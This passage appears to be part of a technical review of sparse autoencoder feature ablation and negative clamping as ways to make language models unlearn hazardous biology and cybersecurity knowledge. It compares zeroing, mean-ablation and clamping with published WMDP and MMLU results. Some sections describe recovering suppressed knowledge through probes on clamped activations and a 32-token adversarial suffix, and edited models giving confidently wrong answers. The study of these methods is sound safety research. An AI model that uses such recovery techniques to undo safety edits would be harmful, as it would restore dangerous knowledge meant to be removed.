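Another of their artificial examples shows how a concept can end up in the error. Two concepts occurred independently, and the SAE again had only one feature, which learned the first concept correctly. The second concept was present 20% of the time with a strength of 1, and the SAE's constant vector b included it with a strength of 0.2. When the second concept is present, the remaining 0.8 must therefore be in the error. A probe could detect it there perfectly, and editing the SAE's only feature would not affect it.

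To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old features had been hedging, their decoder directions should shift along those of the new features, which take over what the old ones had mixed in. They tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Hedging was much stronger at 4,096 features and below, but every SAE had some. Widening an SAE therefore reduces leakage from hedging but increases leakage from absorption.

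Even at a fixed width, what ablating a feature removes depends partly on the random seed used to train the SAE. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on the same layer from different seeds and paired each feature with the feature in another SAE whose direction was closest. Li ablated each feature in a pair separately and compared the changes in the model's output. Two changes counted as the same if their difference was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs met this standard, depending on the layer, model and width, and no randomly shuffled pairs did. Two features that point the same way can still fire in different places, in which case zeroing them removes different things. Li tested image models, and the range could differ for language models.

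### Zero and the mean for a sparse feature

Most SAE features are off at most tokens, so their mean activation is usually close to zero. If a feature fires on 1% of the tokens in ordinary text, with an average activation of 3 when it fires, its mean is 0.03. Setting the feature to that mean is almost the same as setting it to zero.

However, the mean depends heavily on the reference texts. If the same feature fires on 20% of the tokens in a biology forget set, its mean over that set is 0.6. If the researcher averages only over tokens where the feature is active, the mean is 3, and setting the feature to 3 on those tokens would remove very little. A mean-ablation result is hard to interpret without a description of the reference texts.

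A larger mean also causes more side effects, because setting the feature to 0.6 everywhere switches it on at the 99% of ordinary tokens where it is normally off. Zero-ablation leaves the activation at those tokens unchanged.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ran both ablations on single SAE features, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on short tasks such as naming the capital of a country. For mean-ablation, they set a feature to its average over the task's prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, they examined 230 feature-task pairs under zero-ablation. In 67 of these, they estimated that zeroing the feature at earlier tokens affected the answer, but the feature never fired at the last token of the prompt, so zero-ablation left that token's activation at the edited layer unchanged. Mean-ablation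 produced no such cases, because it changes the activation wherever the feature is off.

Their analysis also explains how zero and the mean can have different effects on the output. Let g be the sensitivity of the output to the feature, meaning how much the output changes per small increase in f. For one token position, the average effect of setting the feature to v is approximately

effect ≈ (v − f̄)ḡ − cov(f, g)

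where ḡ is the average sensitivity and cov(f, g) is the covariance, which is positive if the output tends to be more sensitive to the feature when the feature is stronger. With v = 0, the first term is −f̄ḡ. With v = f̄ it disappears, leaving only the covariance term. Zero-ablation thus measures the effect of the feature's average level together with the effect of its variation, while mean-ablation measures only the effect of its variation.

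Neither term is negligible. Under zero-ablation in Gemma-2-2B, Guo and colleagues found that the covariance term was larger than the first term for 34% of the combinations, and in 17% it reversed the sign that the first term alone would have given. The formula is only an approximation for small edits, but for single features it correctly predicted the sign of the actual change in 91% to 97% of cases when they used the sensitivity on each prompt. They were testing such predictions, not trying to establish which ablation is better, so their results do not settle which one leaves less knowledge in the outputs.

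Zeroing a feature can even increase leakage in the outputs. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the feature that ranked first on a statistical measure of importance, the probability rose only to 35.3%. Zeroing the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3% with an edit a quarter of the size, because that feature had been suppressing the correct answer. A feature that fires on biology text could likewise suppress an answer that the researcher wants to remove, and zeroing it would then make that answer more likely.

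### Attention heads and optimal ablation

Much of the concern about zero-ablation comes from work on attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between token positions. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out a systematic way to compare replacements. They distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can damage a model: deletion, which removes information the model needed, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information, so that the model processes the input as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training.

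To separate deletion from spoofing, they look for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the component set to a, original model)

where L measures how far the edited model's predictions are from the original's. They call replacing the component with a* optimal ablation. A constant contains no information about the input, so every constant deletes the same amount. If zero does more damage than a*, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

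Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts in which two people go to a shop and the model has to name the one who receives something. Optimal ablation replaces a component with the constant that does the least damage. For the median component, it did 11.1% as much damage as zero-ablation and 33.0% as much as mean-ablation, so most of the measured effect of zeroing a component was spoofing.

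These figures are for attention heads and MLP blocks (the other main part of a transformer layer), and they probably do not apply to SAE features. A head's output is almost never exactly zero, and later layers were trained on its usual output. A sparse feature, by contrast, is usually zero. If a feature is off at 99% of ordinary tokens, the constant that does the least damage over ordinary text should be close to zero, since any nonzero constant would change the feature's value at nearly every token.

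Zeroing a feature can still spoof the model when the text is on the target topic, because the feature then has the value it would have on some other topic while related features continue to indicate the target. This is undesirable when studying what a head does, but it may be useful for removing knowledge, provided the later layers then process the text as if it were about something else.

Choosing between zero and the mean can reverse a conclusion about an attention head. In one experiment, a researcher trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that fires when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. To find which of the layer's heads drove the feature, the researcher ablated them one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences. Zeroing head 3 reduced the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the same head's output with its mean increased the activation by 7%. Under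 mean-ablation, no head changed the activation by more than about 14%.

The researcher tested only one layer of one model, and measured a feature after ablating a head rather than ablating the feature itself. The result is a reason for caution when using zero-ablation to find where a feature comes from, but it isn't evidence that zeroing an SAE feature is misleading. The two methods agreed on another feature, related to repeated phrasing, which fell by about 30% when the researcher ablated head 6 with either method.

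### The dose axis

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. They take a prompt x and a partner x′ that differ only in the property under study. In their experiments, one contains a true statement and the other a false version of it. If a(x) and a(x′) are the activations of a component on the two prompts, then

m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2

contrast = a(x′) − a(x)

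λ(v) = 2(m − v)/contrast

Here λ is the dose from setting the component to v on prompt x. A dose of 1 leaves the component at its original value, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it its value on the partner prompt. Doses between −1 and 1 keep the component between those two values.

Ahmad and colleagues used the scale for single neurons in four language models, and zero can be an extreme value for a neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 6 on the false one, so the midpoint is 5 and the contrast is 2. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of 5 on the true statement and −5 on the false one, because the contrast has the opposite sign there. Both doses are far outside the natural range.

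Mean-ablation is neutral on average, but it can also give a very large dose to pairs with a small contrast. If the neuron's overall mean is 5, the dose for the pair above is 0. For a pair with activations of 6 and 6.2, the midpoint is 6.1 and the contrast is only 0.2, so the dose on the first prompt is 2 × 1.1/0.2 = 11.

The same scale gives a different picture for a sparse feature. Suppose the feature has activation f on a text about the target and 0 on a similar text about something else. The midpoint is f/2 and the contrast is −f, so the formula becomes

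λ(v) = 2v/f − 1

Setting the feature to zero gives a dose of −1 for any value of f. When f = 3, setting it to a mean of 0.4 gives a dose of −0.73, a slightly weaker edit. Setting it to −20 gives −14.3 when f = 3, and −81 at a token where the feature fires weakly, with f = 0.5.

Setting a sparse feature to zero gives it the value it would naturally have on another topic, and only negative values suppress it further. Zeroing may be too weak when many other features still indicate the target. In Farrell and colleagues' test, zeroing the feature did not noticeably change the answer to a question about bats. Later layers may also offset part of an edit, since Ahmad and colleagues found neurons that oppose a signal less in proportion to the size of the edit.

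The dose describes how far one feature moves, not how strongly the edit affects the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* that even the meaning of "equally strong" can affect a comparison. They used pairs of sentences in which the next word should be "is" or "are", and moved a fixed group of features from their values in one sentence to their values in the other. They did this once with the SAE encoder's feature activations and once with activations refitted to the same dictionary. The refitted activations reconstructed h at least as well. They then rescaled the refitted edit to match the strength of the encoder's edit.

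On 304 inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder's edit made the model prefer the other sentence's answer 175 times. When Zhang and colleagues matched the total length of the vectors that the two edits added, the refitted edit failed in 11 of those 175 cases and succeeded in one new case. When they instead matched how much the edits changed the model's next-token probabilities, the two edits produced the same decision on every input. Comparing zero and the mean at equal strength also requires choosing which measure of strength to match. The experiment also shows that fᵢ depends on how the activations are computed as well as on h, so a different method changes how much zeroing the feature subtracts.

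### Zeroing more features

If one feature contains only part of the target, the obvious response is to zero more of them. The researcher who studied repeated words in Gemma-2-2B also did this. The model had to continue sequences of the form A B … A with B, and did so correctly about 58% of the time before any features were removed. The researcher ranked the features by how much more they fired on these sequences than on similar ones without the repetition, then ablated the top few together:

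| Features ablated | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 4.7 |
| 25 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 10.1 |

Accuracy fell by about half a point for each of the first five features ablated, and by about 0.05 points for each of the last 25. Ablating 50 random features lowered it by less than one point in total, so the top 50 did matter to the task. But the model still got about 48% of the sequences right without them. The remaining ability could depend on features further down the ranking, or later layers could find the repeated word themselves by attending to the earlier tokens.

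The result also varied with the SAE. Ablating the top 50 features in two more SAEs, trained from different seeds, lowered accuracy by 18.8 and 12.2 points. A single curve like this one is therefore a rough guide to how many features to ablate.

An edit can have a large effect on the output without removing its target. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that much of the average effect of zeroing came from a small group of features closely aligned with the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. In GPT-2, excluding these features, 2.3% of the total, from the ranking reduced the average effect of zeroing a top-50 feature from 0.0966 to 0.0130 nats. In Gemma-2-2B, the average fell from 0.0159 to 0.0087 nats. If a feature affects predictions on all kinds of text, zeroing it can have a large effect that consists mostly of side effects.

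Choosing features better may help more than adding more of them. Guo and colleagues selected sets of up to ten features by estimating the effect of zeroing each one from its activation and the output's sensitivity to it. They compared these with sets of the same size selected by how closely each feature's activation correlated with the model's output. On prompts they had not used for selection, zeroing the sets chosen by estimated effect had a larger effect in all 28 combinations of model and task. Their measure does not capture the direction of the effect, so a researcher who wants to remove an answer also has to check that zeroing the features makes that answer less likely.

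## Clamping a feature to a negative value

Negative clamping pushes a feature below zero, but only at tokens where it was active:

fᵢ′ = −c if fᵢ > 0

fᵢ′ = 0 if fᵢ = 0

Here c is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The edit subtracts (fᵢ + c)dᵢ from h at each token where the feature fires and changes nothing at other tokens. Most published results on removing knowledge with SAEs come from this rule.

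In the worked example, the on-topic token had 4.7 along d₁, and zeroing feature 1 left 1.7. A clamp with c = 20 subtracts 23 and leaves −18.3. The result does not depend on how strongly the feature fired. If f₁ had been 0.5 and everything else the same, the token would have started at 2.2 and also ended at −18.3:

| Edit to feature 1 | On-topic, f₁ = 3 | On-topic, f₁ = 0.5 | Off-topic, f₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
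| None | 4.7 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| Zero | 1.7 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| Clamp, c = 20 | −18.3 | −18.3 | −0.1 |

A value of −1.7 would be enough to cancel what feature 2 and the error contribute along d₁ at the on-topic tokens. The clamp is more than ten times that size, so it mostly adds a large new vector to the residual stream.

### Activations the model has not met before

An ordinary SAE never produces a negative activation. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the usual SAE encoders as a single step of a standard method for finding sparse codes. It shows that the three common activation functions (ReLU, JumpReLU, which has a higher cut-off, and TopK, which keeps the k largest values) all correspond to penalties that forbid negative values. The SAE therefore adds only positive multiples of dᵢ during training, and nothing in training gives a meaning to −20dᵢ.

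A negative multiple of a feature's direction may still represent a concept in the language model. Zhu and colleagues point out that many concepts have two opposite ends, such as male and female, which an ordinary SAE has to split between two features. They trained a variant that keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, and one of its features was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. If a model represents gender along a single axis, clamping a "male" feature to −20 might write "female" into the activation instead of removing gender. Virology has no obvious opposite, so it is harder to predict how a large negative value of a virology feature would affect later layers.

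The size of the negative value, rather than its sign, takes the activation out of its normal range. The off-topic token in the example already has −0.1 along d₁ without any edit. If dᵢ has length 1, the clamp moves h by a distance of fᵢ + c. When several clamped features fire at the same token, their shifts combine, and for k features with perpendicular directions the total distance is at least c√k. Ten such features with c = 100 move the activation by more than 316.

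In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) clamped features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that interesting changes in behavior usually required values outside the range they had observed for the feature. At around 100 times the observed maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. This is probably because, as *ScopeSAE* (2026) explains, a larger clamp moves the activations further from those that occurred in training, until the model's later computations stop being coherent. Doubling the strength from 10 to 20 made the side effects worse for every type of SAE the paper compared.

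Templeton and colleagues measured clamps in multiples of each feature's maximum, whereas Farrell and colleagues used raw activation units. A raw value of −20 can be a large edit in one SAE and a small one in another, depending on the size of the activations at that layer. Clamp values are therefore hard to compare between models or layers unless the researcher also reports the typical size of fᵢ or h.

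Muhamed and colleagues give a rough formula for how much more clamping a feature changes the model's predictions than zeroing it. If the output responds linearly to the feature, the expected change from zeroing is proportional to the average of fᵢ², and the expected change from clamping to −c is proportional to the average of (fᵢ + c)². With fᵢ = 3, the squared term is 9 for zeroing, 529 for c = 20 and 41,209 for c = 200. A real model won't respond linearly over such distances, but the formula shows that when c is large, the feature's original activation hardly affects the size of the edit.

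### One feature and one question

Farrell and colleagues began with single features in gemma-2b-it. They trained their own SAE for layer 9, on 120 million tokens of OpenWebText, with about 20 features active on an average token. Their main example is feature 9163 and WMDP-Bio question 841, the question about antibiotic resistance in bats. They set the feature to a series of values wherever it was active and recorded the probability of each answer:

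| Value of feature 9163 | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | No noticeable change in the answer |
| −5 | Little change |
| −10 to −15 | The right answer loses probability |
| About −20 | A different answer has a probability above 0.99 |
| Down to −30 | Accuracy on the MMLU questions still steady |

Clamp values between −20 and −30 reversed this answer without visibly lowering the MMLU score. The reversal also held in 19 of 24 reorderings of the options.

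Setting the feature to zero had already deleted everything it contributed, and going on to −20 deletes nothing more of it. The change in the table around −15 is therefore weak evidence that the model lost the fact at that point. In Li and Janson's terms, most of the change is spoofing rather than deletion, since the answer moved only when the edit inserted a vector that the model would not normally produce. Some of the extra push may cancel traces of the same concept that overlapping features write along d, but a plot of answer probabilities is not enough to distinguish that from simple disruption.

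### Many features at once

One feature affects only some questions, so Farrell and colleagues went on to clamp groups of features. For gemma-2b-it they chose the features by attribution, meaning an estimate of how much each feature contributes to a particular answer. The procedure for each question that the model reliably got right was:

1. Take the model's score for the correct option minus the average of its scores for the wrong ones.
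2. Find how sensitive that difference is to each feature, and multiply by the feature's activation.
3. Clamp each of the top 20 features to −20 and check whether the answer changes.
4. Discard features that also cause too many errors (usually more than 0 to 3 out of 300) on unrelated MMLU questions.

Farrell and colleagues also recommend checking each feature's added loss, because 3% to 5% of the features added a huge amount of loss without removing any more knowledge. This selection did slightly better than ranking features by how often they fire on the forget set, but it uses the test questions themselves, so it can pick features that happen to suit those questions. They also tried a version that selected features on one part of the questions and tested them on another.

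For gemma-2-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues used the simpler method of ranking features by firing frequency. They clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at layer 3, with values of c from 1 to 100, and compared the results with RMU on the 522 of 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions that the unedited model reliably answered. (One copy of the paper misprints this count, but Muhamed and colleagues also got 522 with the same filter.) Clamping several features removed several biology topics together. For the same removal, the SAE edits lowered MMLU accuracy more than RMU did but seemed to increase loss on web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before they could compete with fine-tuning.

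Muhamed and colleagues later ran the same kind of clamp as a baseline for a method of their own, on the same model. They tried 150 combinations of clamp value, number of features and limit on firing in the retain set, and 280 settings of RMU. For each method they reported the setting with the lowest WMDP accuracy that kept at least 99% of the original MMLU accuracy. They also tested the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where the model reliably answered 275 of 1,987 questions:

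| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Negative clamp | 59.22% | 99.03% | 52.73% | 99.19% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% | 88.00% | 99.19% |

The clamp came second to RMU on biology, as in the original result, but was far ahead on cybersecurity. Muhamed and colleagues suspect that the smaller cybersecurity forget set hurt RMU's performance, since fine-tuning needs more data than picking features does. So which method works better seems to depend on the topic, and the usual summary that RMU beats SAE clamping is based only on biology.

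Clamping caused small but uneven damage in the biology test. The model kept 100% of its accuracy in history, geography and computer science, but only 96.47% in human aging, the closest of the four subjects to biology. This would be expected if the clamped features are also used for ordinary biology. Fluency hardly changed. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's replies in conversation, the clamped model scored 7.33 and the unedited one 7.36, a difference well within the variation between runs.

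The best clamp for biology used only 5 features with c = 200, and the best for cybersecurity used 10 features with c = 500. Clamping a few features very strongly can evidently keep MMLU accuracy within the limit. With 20 or 30 features, Muhamed and colleagues found that clamps above 100 removed the target knowledge but also lowered MMLU accuracy. Farrell and colleagues tested gemma-2-2b-it with at least 10 features and no value beyond 100, so their plots may have missed the best combination.

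The choice of which features to clamp also matters. Muhamed and colleagues ranked features by squared activation instead of firing frequency, comparing each feature's average fᵢ² on the forget set with its average on the retain set. At equal clamp strengths, this gave WMDP-Bio scores about 8% lower on average, with similar MMLU accuracy. This is slightly surprising because, if a large clamp makes the original activation irrelevant, how often a feature fires should predict the clamp's effect better than how strongly it fires. Perhaps strong firing indicates that a feature really represents the topic, while weak firing is more often noise.

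### The claim that zeroing is ineffective

Farrell and colleagues state in their abstract that zero-ablation is ineffective and that negative values seem to be necessary. Later work has largely assumed this. Karvonen and colleagues, whose co-authors include Farrell and Lau, use only negative values in SAEBench's unlearning test. Muhamed and colleagues sweep c from 10 to 500 and do not test zero.

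The evidence for the claim is limited. Its clearest support is the table above, which covers one feature, one question and one layer of a 2-billion-parameter model. About 20 features are active on each token, so zeroing one leaves roughly 19, and several of those may also concern bacteria, bats or antibiotics. It is therefore not very surprising that the answer survived. The result shows that feature 9163 was not the only route to the answer, but zeroing could still work well on a complete set of features.

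None of these three studies reports WMDP-Bio accuracy after zeroing 50 or 500 biology features while leaving unrelated features alone. In the gemma-2-2b-it experiments with many features, the mildest setting was −1, which is past zero. SAEBench zeroes groups of 5 to 500 features, but only in SCR and TPP, which measure probe accuracy.

Zeroing may still leave more knowledge in the outputs than a clamp does, because split and absorbed features, the reconstruction error and later layers can all carry that knowledge after a feature is zeroed. A clamp that pushes hard enough in a harmful direction can overwhelm all of these at once. If a clamp succeeds where zeroing failed, it may just be hiding that the list of features is incomplete.

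The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that zeroing a single biology feature did little in the case Farrell and colleagues showed, and that negative values had a large effect. A sweep that includes c = 0 for every group size would show how zeroing larger groups of features compares, with almost no extra compute.

### Random directions in place of the real ones

If a clamp works mainly by disruption, the direction of the edit might not matter much. Farrell and colleagues tested this by replacing the decoder vectors with random ones while keeping the encoder, so the edit still applied at the same tokens. They compared the WMDP-Bio accuracy and added loss of the two versions at several clamp values.

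If the features' own directions remove more knowledge than random directions for the same added loss, then the choice of direction matters. If random directions do equally well, the SAE is only detecting biology text, and adding any large vector to the activations on that text would work as well. Clamping would then be close to RMU, which also uses a random direction but has to learn through fine-tuning which text to disturb.

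The two models gave opposite results, so they don't support a general conclusion about whether decoder directions matter. They also differed in too many other ways to identify the cause of the disagreement, including the layer, the SAE and its training data. The comparison in gemma-2b-it also favoured the real decoder directions over random ones, because it used the features that had caused no MMLU errors when clamped along their real directions.

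This result weakens the claim that the edit removes specific knowledge. If meaningless vectors work just as well, a person can still see when the edit is applied but learns nothing from the vector it adds.

### Confident wrong answers

With the feature clamped to about −20, gemma-2b-it assigned a probability of more than 0.99 to a wrong option on the bat question, so it was confidently wrong rather than unsure. Even if the remaining probability were split evenly among the other three options, the entropy of its answer, a measure of uncertainty, would be at most about 0.1 bits, compared with 2 bits for an even split over all four.

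This does not meet the usual standard for forgetting, which *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes as performance on the forget set at the level of random chance, or of a model that never saw the material in training. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) proposes a sharper test, which turns an open question into yes-or-no questions, one for each possible answer. A model that has lost the fact should be close to undecided on each, or reply that it does not know. A firm "no" to the correct answer would suggest that something is still acting on the connection between question and answer.

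*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) raises a different objection to invented answers, which is that they mislead the user more than openly admitting ignorance does. It also describes a check for models that seem to admit ignorance. The researcher offers "I don't know" as an extra option, then replaces its text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California, keeping it in the same position. A model that picks the option for its meaning should stop picking it after the swap, whereas a clamped model that is merely disoriented might pick either version.

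If the purpose is to keep dangerous biology from a person who wants to misuse it, a confident wrong answer may protect at least as well as no answer. A single confident error is also weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because people and models that never learned a subject can hold firm misconceptions about it too. A score well below chance over many questions is stronger evidence, and someone could exploit it. If a clamped model got only 5% of four-choice questions right, a person who knew about the clamp could rule out its answer and guess among the other three. They would be right 32% of the time, compared with 25% without the model.

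What counts as chance is hard to judge, though. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. They also tested gemma-2b-it without the question in the prompt, and it still picked the right option in all 24 orderings for 39 (23%) of the 172 questions it had answered reliably. It must have either used cues in the options' wording or recognised which statement was true.

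Suppose cues in the wording explain all 39. A model that had lost every relevant fact but could still use those cues would get the 39 right and a quarter of the other 133, for a score of 42%. A clamp that lowers the score to 25% would then have removed some test-taking ability along with the knowledge, and one that lowers it only to 42% may have removed all the relevant knowledge. The true baseline is between the two figures, since some of the 39 answers probably drew on biology.

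### The mark that a clamp leaves

All the results so far concern the outputs. The clamping rule also affects the other kind of leakage, information that a probe can read from the activations. This follows from the arithmetic and is not an experimental finding.

A clamped feature has the value −c at every token where it was active and 0 everywhere else. Its values therefore still show where it fired, as they do when the feature is set to its mean only where it was active, but the difference between active and inactive tokens is much larger. In the worked example, the gap along d₁ between the on-topic and off-topic tokens was 4.8 before any edit and 1.8 after zeroing. Clamping to −20 increases the gap to 18.2 and reverses which group is higher.

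How easily a probe can read that depends on how much else varies along d₁. Suppose this other variation is normally distributed across tokens around the example's values, with a standard deviation of 2, and the probe's threshold is halfway between the two groups. The probe would misclassify about 12% of tokens in the unedited model, 33% after zeroing, and about 3 in a million after the clamp. Raising c to remove more knowledge from the outputs makes the two groups even easier to tell apart.

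The encoder computes fᵢ from h, so h already contained the information that the feature was active before the clamp was applied. But an edit meant to remove a topic now labels the tokens that belong to it. The label's accuracy depends on how selective the feature is, and researchers choose features because they fire often on the forget set and rarely elsewhere. If a feature fires on 20% of biology tokens and 1% of ordinary ones, then in an equal mixture of the two, a marked token is 20 times as likely to come from the biology text as from the ordinary text.

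A frozen probe would miss this leakage because it was trained to treat a high value along d₁ as a sign of biology, so it classifies a token at −18.3 as unrelated to biology. Refitting the probe can reverse the sign of its weight on d₁, and it then works better than before.

Running the SAE again on the clamped activation is equally misleading. In the example, the encoder vector that avoids interference from feature 2 is e₁ = (1, −0.75), and the clamped activation is (−18.3, 1.6). Their dot product is −19.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the SAE would show feature 1 as inactive, just as on an off-topic token. It would still read feature 2 correctly as 2 and reconstruct (1.2, 1.6). The entire trace of the clamp would be in the reconstruction error, (−19.5, 0), which an inspection of individual features would miss.

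The model's later layers never learned to treat a large negative value as a sign of biology, so they are unlikely to recover the answer from this mark on their own. Someone with access to the activations could train a probe on it, and fine-tuning the later layers with the clamp in place might teach them to use it. But the mark shows only that the text is about biology, not which answer is correct, unless the feature fires on the correct option, as it mainly did in the bat question. More generally, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that behavior suppressed by SAE edits was largely recoverable with the clamp still in place.

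Setting the feature to −20 at every token would remove the mark. The on-topic token would still have −18.3 along d₁ and the off-topic one would have −20.1, so the gap would return to the 1.8 that zeroing leaves. But this would apply the full shift to every token, including those in text unrelated to biology. Clamping only where fᵢ > 0 prevents the resulting damage to ordinary text, but also creates the mark.

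## Clamping only when the text is on the target topic

A negative clamp strong enough to suppress biology answers also fires on text unrelated to biology. Suppose a researcher clamps 20 features, each of which fires on only 0.1% of ordinary tokens. If they fire independently, at least one fires in 86% of ordinary 100-token texts. Each time, the clamp moves the activation by more than c, so raising c to remove more biology also harms the model's performance on these texts more.

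The rule that Farrell and colleagues introduced clamps a feature if it has a positive activation at even a single token. It might clamp a feature for viral infections because the feature activates on the word "virus" in an article about computers. Later methods require stronger evidence that the text is on the target topic.

### A higher threshold and a separate trigger

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) tested two such changes at layer 7 of gemma-2-2b, the base model without chat training. The researchers chose features that fired often on hazardous biology text and hardly ever on harmless biology text (for example, on no more than 0.01% of tokens).

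Their first method, Clamp Prime, clamps a feature only where its activation exceeds a small positive threshold t:

fᵢ′ = −c if fᵢ > t, and fᵢ′ = fᵢ otherwise

Their second method, Refusal Clamp, uses the topic features only as a trigger. Where any of them exceeds t, the edit sets a different feature r to −c. An automatically written label associates r with refusing requests.

To compare methods with a single number, Khoriaty and colleagues defined the Alignment score. It starts from retention, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives the edit:

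R = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25), with results above 1 counted as 1 and results below 0 as roughly 0

Alignment = R on MMLU × (1 − R on WMDP-Bio)

A perfect removal scores 1. The unedited model scores 0, and so does a model that guesses on everything. The accuracies below are for all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions and 725 MMLU questions, without the filter for questions that the model reliably answers:

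| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | R, WMDP-Bio | R, MMLU | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 58.60% | 57.10% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.50% | 58.34% | 19.35% | 100% | 0.8065 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.85% | 55.17% | 14.44% | 93.08% | 0.7964 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.18% | 53.52% | 6.49% | 87.97% | 0.8226 |

(The formula gives slightly higher MMLU retention for the two clamps, 94.0% and 88.8%, but the ranking stays the same.)

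Refusal Clamp has the best Alignment score because extra forgetting can offset extra damage in the formula. It lost 12% of the model's above-chance accuracy on MMLU, while RMU lost none. If a method had to keep 99% of the original MMLU accuracy, both clamps would fail and RMU would rank first. Some of the damage may come from imprecise triggers, since the ten trigger features include one labelled as cybersecurity threats and another as health and safety rules for public spaces.

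It is also unclear whether the higher threshold helped. Khoriaty and colleagues argue that features are rarely at exactly zero, so a clamp triggered by any activation above zero fires too often. But the Gemma 2 SAEs use JumpReLU, which already sets weak activations to zero, so the 0.05 threshold used for Refusal Clamp may exclude few additional tokens. The published list of edits for the best Clamp Prime model specifies the ordinary clamp, with five features set to −300 and no threshold.

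Refusal Clamp is useful for studying leakage because it leaves every topic feature unchanged. It changes h only along the decoder direction of feature r, so a refitted probe at layer 7 could still recover whatever the topic features contribute outside that direction. The clamp value of −500 also marks the tokens where a topic feature fired. Yet Refusal Clamp produced the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy of the three methods. Because the edit removed almost nothing about biology, the drop must come from disrupting the later layers.

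The model's replies fit this explanation. Khoriaty and colleagues searched for a string of 32 tokens that, added to a biosecurity question, would make the model answer correctly. Both the RMU model and the Refusal Clamp model kept producing gibberish. Neither refused, and clamping a refusal feature to a large negative value is unlikely to cause refusals. The failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because it covered only one question. Khoriaty and colleagues also concede that their failure to break RMU suggests their attack was too weak, since stronger attacks have broken established unlearning methods.

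### Triggers for tokens and for whole texts

Clamp Prime and Refusal Clamp use token-level triggers, which are checked separately at each token. A sequence-level trigger is checked once for the whole text, and if it fires, the edit applies to every token. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) compared the two as ways to reduce toxic language in *Breaking Bad Tokens*. When a feature exceeded 10% of its maximum activation, they subtracted a multiple of its decoder direction, either at the triggering tokens or throughout the text.

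The sequence-level trigger reduced toxicity more than the token-level trigger at both layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the token-level trigger did best. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger, because the sequence-level version subtracted only the strongest triggered feature, while the token-level version subtracted all triggered features.

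A sequence-level trigger is useful for removing knowledge because it also reaches tokens where the chosen features are off, such as the last token of a question, from which the model produces its answer. But a single active token is too little evidence for editing a whole text, since in the example above it would flag 86% of ordinary texts.

### Dynamic SAE Guardrails

Muhamed and colleagues use a stricter sequence-level trigger in their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG). On WMDP-Bio, with an SAE at layer 3 of gemma-2-2b-it, it works as follows:

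1. For each feature, compute the average of fᵢ² on the forget set and on the retain set, and divide the first by the second.
2. Keep the 5% of features with the highest ratios, about 800 of 16,000. From these, choose the 20 with the highest average fᵢ² on the forget set.
3. For each text in the retain set, compute ρ, the share of tokens at which at least one chosen feature is active.
4. Set a threshold τ at the 95th percentile of these shares, so that about 5% of the retain texts exceed it.
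5. For each new text, compute ρ. If ρ > τ, set all 20 features to −c at every token, including tokens where they were inactive. Otherwise, change nothing.

In theory, the first step compares features better than ranking by activation alone. The effect of zeroing a feature is roughly its average fᵢ² times a factor kᵢ, which depends on how sensitive the output is to that feature. Dividing the forget average by the retain average cancels kᵢ, so the ratios are comparable between features. The ranking in the second step does not account for kᵢ, so a feature can rank highly even if it has little effect on the output.

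DSG did much better than the earlier methods when each had to keep at least 99% of the original MMLU accuracy. After DSG, the model still correctly answered 29.64% of the WMDP-Bio questions it had known, compared with 50.00% after RMU and 59.22% after the ungated clamp. On the cybersecurity questions, DSG lowered accuracy to 26.74%. A larger search does not explain DSG's advantage, because Muhamed and colleagues tried only 48 settings of it, far fewer than for either of the other methods. DSG also had the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy at every level of MMLU accuracy above 95%, so the result does not depend on the 99% limit.

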